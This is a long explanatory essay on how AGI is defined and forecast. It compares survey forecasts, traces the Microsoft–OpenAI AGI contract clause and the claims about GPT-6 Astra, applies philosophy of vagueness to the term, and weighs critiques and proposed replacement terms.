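People have acted on the idea of AGI for years without a good test for it. Researchers have forecast when it will arrive, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote it into a contract that governed billions of dollars, and in September 2026 OpenAI's president said he thought it was here. Some of the disagreements that followed were about what machines could do, and others were about what the word meant. A dispute is about the definition if the two sides would still disagree after seeing a complete record of what a system can and can't do.

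### Forecasts for every task and every occupation

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey's answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

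Of these researchers, 1,714 estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. AI Impacts defined this as the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, which 774 researchers answered, was about "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

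Both questions include physical work, so they cover more than the full-automation target. They are also more precise than the Charter definition, because respondents had to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the survey's results. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

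| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In all four surveys, researchers put the automation of every occupation more than half a century after the date when machines can do every task. This order is strange because an occupation is either a set of tasks or one large task, so a machine that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates also moved in opposite directions.

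AI Impacts often gives different versions of a question to different random groups, so the gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. If these groups were chosen at random, they should have held much the same views about AI, and the gap would come from the questions rather than from disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

### Why the two dates differ

Besides their definitions, the questions differed in what researchers had to do first and what they were told to assume. Before estimating when every occupation could be automated, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking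 about "tasks" in general. Only researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Much smaller changes than these affected researchers' answers. Half of the researchers estimated the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half estimated its chance of happening by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the estimated date for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

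Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the individual answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Among researchers who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. So the gap doesn't come from the way AI Impacts combined the answers.

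He also found that opinion about occupations was polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of researchers put the chance of full automation near zero and another put it near certainty, a split that the combined date of 2116 does not show. Answers about tasks also varied widely, but did not form two such distinct groups.

Some researchers may have misunderstood the occupation question. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and a reader could easily forget the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AGI forecasts for the RAND Corporation, describe this milestone as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey's instructions excluded deployment. If specialists reviewing the survey could make this mistake, respondents could too.

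There may also be a real difference between tasks and jobs. Small errors add up over a long job, so a researcher who pictures tasks as short, separate exercises could sensibly expect jobs to be automated later. But this can't easily explain a gap of 69 years, because running a project from start to finish is also a task, and so is designing the software that connects its steps. A machine that beat people at every task would beat them at those too.

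Framing therefore seems to explain much of the gap, and misunderstanding seems to add to it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and according to Portfolio, the team behind the latest survey still considers it unclear. They could learn more by giving both questions the same introduction and removing the four occupations that come first. If the gap then shrank to a few years, the remaining difference might reflect a real belief that jobs are harder to automate than tasks.

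Adamczewski treats the questions as two ways of asking about one event and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance of it happening by 2073. He worries that people who see two dates will pick the one they like. Of 20 papers he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks. Combining the answers is reasonable if both groups were forecasting the same event, but someone who sees only 2073 wouldn't know that a change of wording can move the date by decades.

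The latest survey is also dated, because the 1,580 researchers whose answers AI Impacts analysed responded before GPT-5 existed. About 10% of the people invited took part. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used to find participants. Those researchers might have given earlier dates, but their absence would not explain why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart.

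### Forecasts with other definitions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids much of this ambiguity by listing tests. To settle its question about "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn an old video game from limited practice. For its question about the "first general AI system", the system must pass a longer Turing test, score highly across dozens of academic subjects, program well and use a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

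On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. The four-year difference is easy to interpret because anyone can read which tests make the second milestone harder. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such lists of tests have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even when the tests include robotics.

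However, a list of tests can be precise without measuring what people care about. A system could prove open theorems and still leave the weaker question unresolved because nobody had tested it on the video game. Another system could pass every test for the stronger system and still be unable to run a payroll department.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a definition of AGI that is much closer to the full-automation target. It requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming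 AGI did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The table sets these forecasts beside the latest ones from AI Impacts.

| Forecast | Physical work | Standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not required | Four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One assembly task | Four harder tests | October 2032 |
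| AI Impacts, every task | Included | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mostly excluded | 90th-percentile professional in every occupation covered | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Included | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2098 |

The 2050 date isn't directly comparable with the other survey dates. An 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The expert forecast would be later than 2050 if it were calculated on the same basis as the AI Impacts dates.

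It is hard to say how much of the difference between 2042 and 2050 comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. It also requires a machine to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, and most of a panel to agree that it has, which should make the date later. The two groups also surveyed different people, more than a year apart.

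Agreeing on a definition would not make people agree on a date. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. These people disagree about facts, such as how far current methods can go.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had far more at stake in the definition of AGI than forecasters, who mainly risk confusing readers if they choose an odd one. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the resulting clause would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

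OpenAI's published description of its structure gave its nonprofit board the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, using the Charter definition. In the contract with Microsoft, AGI therefore meant a system that the board judged to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft could have seen the same test results and disagreed, arguing, for example, that "work" includes building houses or that the board should count hours instead of pay. The board also belonged to OpenAI, which stood to gain control of the technology.

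According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a different test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The threshold was based on what those investors were owed, not on human abilities.

The reported test was whether an OpenAI system had the "ability" to generate $100 billion. That is a prediction, so it is harder to check than past earnings. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach the total, and by then better systems would probably have replaced it. The result would therefore depend on the period allowed and on assumptions about competitors. A machine that could do every job might fail the test if rivals sold equally good machines and drove the price down to the cost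 of running them.

The profit test replaced a mostly definitional question with a mostly factual one, about future markets rather than the machine. That may have suited the companies, because Microsoft needed to know that it wouldn't lose access to the technology before it had made its money back, and a test of human-level ability could not guarantee that.

The companies changed the procedure again in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until verification. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not publish it, so outsiders could not know what standard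 the panel would apply.

A panel makes it harder for one company to interpret the definition in its own favour. But it can't make a vague definition exact, and its members would have had to choose among the readings that Microsoft and OpenAI might otherwise have disputed. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, a choice that moved the date of AGI by one year would have been worth $10 billion.

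On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler thinks OpenAI agreed to the change so that it could sell its models through Amazon's cloud service. In exchange, it gave up the power that the clause had given it over Microsoft, which was to withdraw its technology on reaching AGI. On this account, the companies made the change for commercial reasons, before any attempt to apply the clause had produced an absurd result. But the change does suggest that both preferred a fixed date to a threshold they might have to argue about.

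### Did human-level AI already exist in early 2026?

While Microsoft and OpenAI were settling on dates, researchers were arguing about whether AI had already reached the milestone. In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Chen and three co-authors argued that AI had reached human-level general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say Chen and his co-authors rely heavily on benchmark performance and treat success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI. People who think AGI has arrived also point to models' fluency in many subjects and solutions to open mathematics problems.

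There is a sensible argument behind this. We usually judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. If a machine converses as well as people do and answers hard questions in dozens of fields, it seems arbitrary to demand more of it than of a stranger. People also don't need to be experts at everything to count as generally intelligent.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that success on a benchmark often shows less than it seems to. Their example for the Turing test is Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot whose persona as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. They also cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate after researchers removed key information, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. If a model still gives the right diagnosis without a scan, its original answer may not have depended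 on the scan.

Researchers could test this objection by giving a model familiar cases and altered versions of the same cases, then checking whether its accuracy falls more than doctors' accuracy does. The comparison matters because people also make mistakes when conditions change. If the model's accuracy fell no more than the doctors' did, the objection would be much weaker.

A second objection concerns how models reach their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare them to pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as human evaluators, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence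 or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

Part of this is also factual, since misplaced confidence is a fault that an employer would notice and a better model might not have. But suppose a later model expressed exactly as much doubt as people do and still worked in an entirely different way. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a particular kind of process and someone who cares only about performance could still disagree about whether the model was intelligent, and more tests would not settle the disagreement.

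Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence and the ability to cope with novelty, and that recent claims redefine it, including those that define it by economically useful work. They are right about the research tradition of Goertzel, Legg and Hutter. But Gubrud's 1997 paper, the earliest known use of the term, already required systems that could replace human thinking in industrial and military operations. Both ideas are therefore part of the term's history, so that history can't establish either one as the only true meaning.

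Their economic evidence is weaker than their benchmark evidence. They cite Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 study for the claim that the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. That study estimated which tasks early language models could speed up, so it is weak evidence of what 2026 models can do. They also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on assumptions about how much work firms will find worth automating, so it doesn't show what machines fail to do. They also cite a survey in which only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but those returns depend on how firms deploy AI as well as on what it can do.

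The table sorts the main points in the exchange.

| Point in dispute | Fact or definition? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Models get much worse when cases change slightly | Fact | Tests on altered cases, with people as a comparison |
| Models are too confident when evidence is thin | Fact | Comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy |
| Good performance is enough, whatever the process behind it | Definition | A choice about what the term is for |
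| Passing a Turing test shows general intelligence | Both | Agreeing on the abilities required, then checking whether systems that pass have them |

Settling the two factual points would be useful even if nobody agreed on the others. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well it works for unusual patients, but does not need to know whether the model is AGI.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

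The same argument reached a wider audience after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might look back on this period as the one when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

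In its 10 September assessment of these statements, AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The October 2025 agreement was no longer in force by September. If it had been, Brockman's remark would have raised the awkward question of whether OpenAI was about to declare AGI and ask the panel to verify it.

AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game in 1950. Some of the evidence is very strong. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Other scores were lower, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions.

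AGI Society had no results for Astra on some of the older tests. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models on the imitation game and on the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Using a predecessor's result seems fair for conversation, since a newer model is unlikely to be much worse at it. It is less convincing for a test of originality, where the result depends on a particular creation and whether that system's designers can explain it.

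Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the Nature reply, answered Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, so hardly anyone could do eight of them. One task is to turn written proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI says Astra did this for its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but one proof doesn't show that it could do the same for any proof in the literature.

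Brockman and Marcus could accept all of these scores and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because it meets some definitions of the term and not others.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI as Chen and co-authors understand it | Yes | They thought earlier models had already done so |
| Charter definition | Not shown | It depends on how tasks are weighted and whether physical work counts |
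| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Almost certainly not | In Hong's trial, even a later version fell short of her employer's standard for staff |
| Full-automation target | No | Astra failed more than half the office tasks in AutomationBench |

The last verdict is the clearest. Astra might have passed more of AutomationBench with better software around it, but it would have needed to pass the whole benchmark and complete every other useful task.

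In an October 2026 poll, AI researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed, even though they were given the same definition. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it could never exist.

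With so few respondents, the true share of similar researchers who think AGI exists could easily be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Some of the disagreement may still be about the definition, since the poll did not specify how many tasks make a "wide range". But the researchers also disagreed about whether AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, which future systems will settle. About 52% thought it did, while 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be.

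## Can a vague target still guide AI development?

The phrase "wide range" in the Cybernews poll is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement on this definition. People pursue vague goals all the time. A city can try to become safer, and a student can try to become fluent in French, without anyone deciding exactly what would count as success. Vagueness causes more trouble when something has to happen at a particular point, as it did under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

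### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers study vagueness through a puzzle that scholars usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains it with grains of wheat. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd.

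The same reasoning applies to AGI. A machine that can do none of the 18,796 tasks in O\*NET is not AGI. Learning one more task never seems to turn a machine that isn't AGI into one that is. It would follow that a machine able to do all 18,796 is not AGI either.

The full-automation target avoids the paradox because it is met only when the last task is automated. The Charter definition partly avoids it too, since "most" means more than half once someone has chosen the tasks and their weights. Definitions that require a "wide range" of abilities, or systems "generally smarter than humans", have no such cut-off.

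That does not make them useless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people use vague words successfully all the time, which is partly why most philosophers who study the paradox expect to find a mistake in it.

Some doubtful cases only need better evidence. Researchers may not know whether a certain model could run a company's payroll for a year, but they could find out by running a trial. Evidence can't settle other cases, such as whether 60 occupations out of 100 make a "wide range". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "absolute borderline cases" for questions that no inquiry can answer, such as whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. People can settle such questions only by choosing a boundary.

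### Ambiguity and clusters

"AGI" is vague, and it is also ambiguous because it has several meanings. Nilsson expected a human-level machine to wash dishes, while DeepMind's researchers left out physical work. Asking them what they meant could clear up that difference but wouldn't remove the vagueness. A researcher who explains that she means only non-physical tasks may still have no exact number of them in mind.

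The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because one vague word corresponds to many meanings that are each more precise. On this view, "AGI" has a few very different meanings, and each has many close variants. Speakers can easily say which of the very different meanings they intend, but they have to invent a boundary to choose among the close variants.

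AGI also resembles a cluster concept, which people apply to anything that has enough of the features on a list, whichever ones those are. In 2000 the philosopher Berys Gaut argued that art is a cluster concept. One work might qualify by being beautiful, original and moving, and another, though ugly, by being original, skilful and intellectually challenging.

Generality works this way in Marcus and Brundage's test, since a system can pass by succeeding at any eight of the ten tasks. There are 45 ways to pass with exactly eight, and two passing systems may share only six successes. One might make a Nobel-calibre discovery but fail to follow a film's plot, while another might do the reverse.

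A cluster concept is most useful when its features usually occur together, so that seeing some of them is a good reason to expect the rest. For example, a person who can discuss contract law can normally also remember yesterday's instructions. The same inference would fail for GPT-5, which scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories.

### Claims that hold on every definition

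Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gives the classic account of how to reason with a vague term without choosing a boundary. It considers every exact definition of the term that leaves its clear cases unchanged. For "tall man", such a definition could set the minimum height at 180 cm or 185 cm, but not at 120 cm. A claim is true if it holds under all of these definitions, false if it fails under all of them, and otherwise neither.

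The method also works for competing definitions of AGI. The table shows how it applies to two claims about what an AGI could do, ignoring laws that require a human signature.

| Definition of AGI | "It could do some paid office tasks in dozens of occupations" | "It could replace a firm's entire office staff" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult | Yes | No, since such an adult can't audit a bank |
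| Charter definition, non-physical work only | Yes | Not necessarily, since "most" may leave some tasks to people |
| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Yes | Yes |
| Full-automation target | Yes | Yes |

The claim that machines could compete for tasks in dozens of occupations is safe under any definition of AGI, so a government could plan for that competition without first choosing one. But anyone who claims that AGI could replace a firm's whole staff has to say which definition they mean.

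Eugene Goostman, the 2014 chatbot that posed as a teenager, is clearly not AGI, so a Turing-test definition that included it would not be an acceptable way to make the term precise. Its inability to do office work is therefore not a counterexample to claims about what AGI could do. A more serious limitation is that claims that hold under every acceptable definition tend to be weak. Current models can already do some paid tasks in dozens of occupations, so we learn little about what is still to come from the claim that AGI could do the same.

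If machines eventually meet every definition of AGI, then each definition has a first day on which AGI exists. Under this method, "There will be a first day of AGI" is therefore true, even though no single day is the first under every definition. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, but it may explain why people keep looking for the date of AGI's arrival, since each definition provides one.

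### From far away and close up

In June 2026 Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away but unclear on arrival. The first thousand miles from Chicago are the same whether or not Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area, so a driver doesn't need to settle that question before leaving, but she will need a specific address when she gets near the coast.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term AGI, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions. When all AI was narrow, the differences among these definitions hardly mattered, because listeners understood the general direction. But machine abilities then improved unevenly, and today's best systems meet some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. If the improvement had been smooth, systems might have met all the definitions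 at roughly the same time.

Toner points out that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. When three people discuss AGI, one might mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. She thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when the first ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways.

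Both pictures allow a vague term to be useful while the target is far off, so we need to know whether it is still far enough off. That depends partly on the decision being made. If machines meet all the definitions at different times between 2030 and 2033, a government planning pensions for 2060 can ignore the differences between those definitions, but two companies negotiating a four-year contract can't.

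Researchers could estimate the gap by asking one group of forecasters when AI will meet each of several definitions, with the same introduction to each. The forecasts described earlier, which run from 2028 to 2098, can't show this gap because they come from different people and different kinds of question. It would also help to know whether developers with different definitions are still doing the same work. They are if training a model on office tasks also makes it faster at learning new jobs, but if progress on one no longer helps with the other, they have to choose which to pursue.

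Researchers could more easily test whether people still share an understanding of the term "AGI". They could show people a headline predicting AGI by 2030, describe ten possible systems and ask which would make the headline true. If most readers chose the same systems, Toner would be wrong that the term is confusing.

Toner seems to be right about present systems. People who have seen the same results for GPT-6 Astra still disagree about whether it is AGI. The long-drive analogy fits more distant goals better. Toner accepts the term "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. Although the term is just as fuzzy, it describes something still far from anything that exists.

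### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to using AGI as a single distant goal to direct a whole field. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. A more exact definition would help with only some of these traps.

It would help most with the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested terms as such, and they want researchers to treat disagreements about AGI the way computer scientists treat disagreements about fairness. Computer scientists now widely accept that fairness has several incompatible mathematical definitions, and that arguing about them brings out real conflicts of values.

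An exact definition would also help with the trap of "supercharging bad science", because vague goals make claims hard to refute. If a laboratory calls its new model a step towards AGI, for example, hardly any test result could show otherwise. Vague goals also make it easy to confuse exploratory research, which looks for patterns, with confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. A team that finds a pattern can then present it as what it had set out to prove.

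Researchers take on "generality debt" when they call a system general and put off deciding what it is for. The term is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data and doing well on tasks absent from training. They also cite the argument that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but nobody can specify those conditions for a system advertised as working in any environment.

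The other traps would remain even if everyone agreed on an exact list of tasks. In one, researchers "presume value-neutrality" by treating the choice of goal as purely technical. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence means deciding which are desirable, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think proposals such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence hide that judgement.

In a "goal lottery", luck or money determines which goal people pursue. Deep learning similarly took off in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it were widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the Charter definition a goal lottery because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. They say the same of the race for top benchmark scores, and are sceptical even of the ARC tests, which were meant to encourage new approaches.

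"Normalised exclusion" means leaving out people who ought to have a say. AGI would affect nearly everyone, but because computing is expensive, a few large companies make most of the decisions. Experts in the fields that AGI is supposed to take over often have little influence on what developers build or how the media report it.

Much of the evidence for these traps concerns AI research in general. Researchers chase benchmark scores whether or not they mention AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the goal of AGI makes this worse, but they don't measure by how much. Someone could test their claim by comparing papers that claim progress towards AGI with similar papers that don't, and counting how many in each group state a hypothesis that their results could have refuted.

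Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that the field needs a better definition of AGI rather than a different goal. They concede that careful definitions can reduce some problems, but argue that "intelligence" and "generality" would still attract hype. They prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

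Human benefit is at least as vague a goal as AGI, but its vagueness does less harm because nobody expects a company to declare it achieved. People can use it to judge whether a project is heading in the right direction without agreeing on the end point.

### Is AGI a milestone?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, object specifically to treating AGI as a point of arrival. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly changed world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have any effect.

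Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. Some are based on how a system works inside, such as whether it understands causes as people do, which researchers can't easily observe. Others are based on behaviour in tests, but developers can train systems to pass tests without making them useful. They read the Charter definition as the third kind, based on effects in the world. Whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They therefore call it a category error to use laboratory tests to judge whether a system outperforms people at their jobs.

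Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in their last argument, that until AI has spread everywhere, we won't even know whether a system could in theory automate real work. An employer can find out whether one accountant is competent without hiring many others, and workplace trials like Hong's can do something similar for a model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, that such a trial shows only what a system can do with the permissions it has.

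Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow effects is stronger. They say that AI, like electricity, will change the economy only as firms develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, which they expect to take decades. If a company announced that it had built AGI, other businesses and governments would therefore have no new reason to act. They also conclude that leading another country by a few months matters little, so governments should put more effort into helping people use AI well than into being first to build AGI.

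In May 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could still have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. This exception arose from a contract, so it supports the view that no threshold matters in itself.

The argument is weaker for AI that speeds up AI research, because an AI company can use its own software without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks to slow this process, but they admit they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI don't track this process, since a system could meet them and still be far from improving itself.

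### What a rough aim can do

The history of the term "AGI" shows that a rough aim can direct research. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that Goertzel wanted a name for his book that would also organise a new research community. The term did this without an exact definition, because in 2002 hardly anyone could have mistaken an existing program for AGI. Researchers only needed to know that another chess program was the wrong kind of project.

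A target can also organise an inquiry even if no one reaches it. *What will remain for people to do* defines AGI as machines that can do all economically useful tasks more productively than people, then asks what paid work would be left for people and concludes that some would. The question would be worth asking even if no machine ever met the definition, just as physicists learn from imagining frictionless surfaces.

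A vague target can also help to warn people. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale. People don't need an exact threshold to take such a warning seriously. The warning is useful if the accompanying advice makes sense under every reasonable definition of the target. Stronger unemployment insurance probably passes this test, while telling young people not to train as lawyers doesn't.

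But the public may not hear a warning as the speaker intends. In *AI's big messaging pivot* (Noahpinion, May 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says that Anthropic's leaders consider progress in AI inevitable and want society to prepare. He thinks most people see it as a choice for society, so the warning sounds like a threat. A clearer definition of AGI wouldn't solve this problem, because the disagreement is about whether anyone could stop AI progress.

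### Comparing the replacements

Critics of AGI have suggested several replacements, which suit different purposes.

| Replacement | Decisions it could guide | When people would know it had been met |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Which research methods to pursue | After agreeing on which tasks matter, then testing how fast it learns them |
| Transformative AI | Long-term plans for work, education and welfare | After its effects had spread |
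| An automated coder | Security at AI companies, and forecasts of AI research | When the company no longer needed human programmers |
| A definition written for one decision | That decision | When the chosen examiner certified it |

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are not general either. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They think this goal's emphasis on fast learning favours methods such as self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, and building world models, which help a system plan by predicting what will happen next. The goal can therefore help a researcher choose what to work on. But someone has to decide which tasks are "important", and that word is even harder to apply than "economically valuable", for which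 there are at least wage data.

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition addresses what most people care about, but nobody could apply it while the change was happening. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year. At 2.5%, an economy takes about 28 years to double, so an observer in any one year would have seen little sign of a revolution. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait decades to learn whether the model is transformative.

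Toner recommends naming a specific milestone and explaining why it would matter. Fully automated AI research might make progress much faster, AI that adapts as well as people might cause permanent job losses, and AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer need people. An automated coder, a system that could do all the programming at an AI company, is a narrower milestone on the way to automated research. The company could check whether its programmers still had any code to write, but the result would be very weak evidence about other jobs, such as nursing.

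Specific milestones can also become less exact over time. In October 2025, OpenAI aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, The Decoder reports, it instead expected AI systems to be doing "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, working alongside people. Perplexity, which OpenAI later proposed as a basis for safety thresholds, is by contrast an exact number, but it doesn't correspond to any particular task.

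Aguilera Briones's framework helps a public body judge whether a definition is fit for a decision it has to make. He doesn't propose a new definition himself. He compares his approach with what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The framework has five criteria for scoring a definition, and an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check and who may change it.

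He applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or efficient learning did not. Definitions based on economic effects were inconclusive, because there was no evidence that AI had replaced enough labour.

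The audit is the most useful part of the framework, because exact wording can't prevent a conflict of interest. It would have exposed the main problem with the original AGI clause, which let OpenAI judge its own success. The scores are less certain, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself. He says others need to apply the framework independently before it counts as validated.

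### Coherent but unwanted

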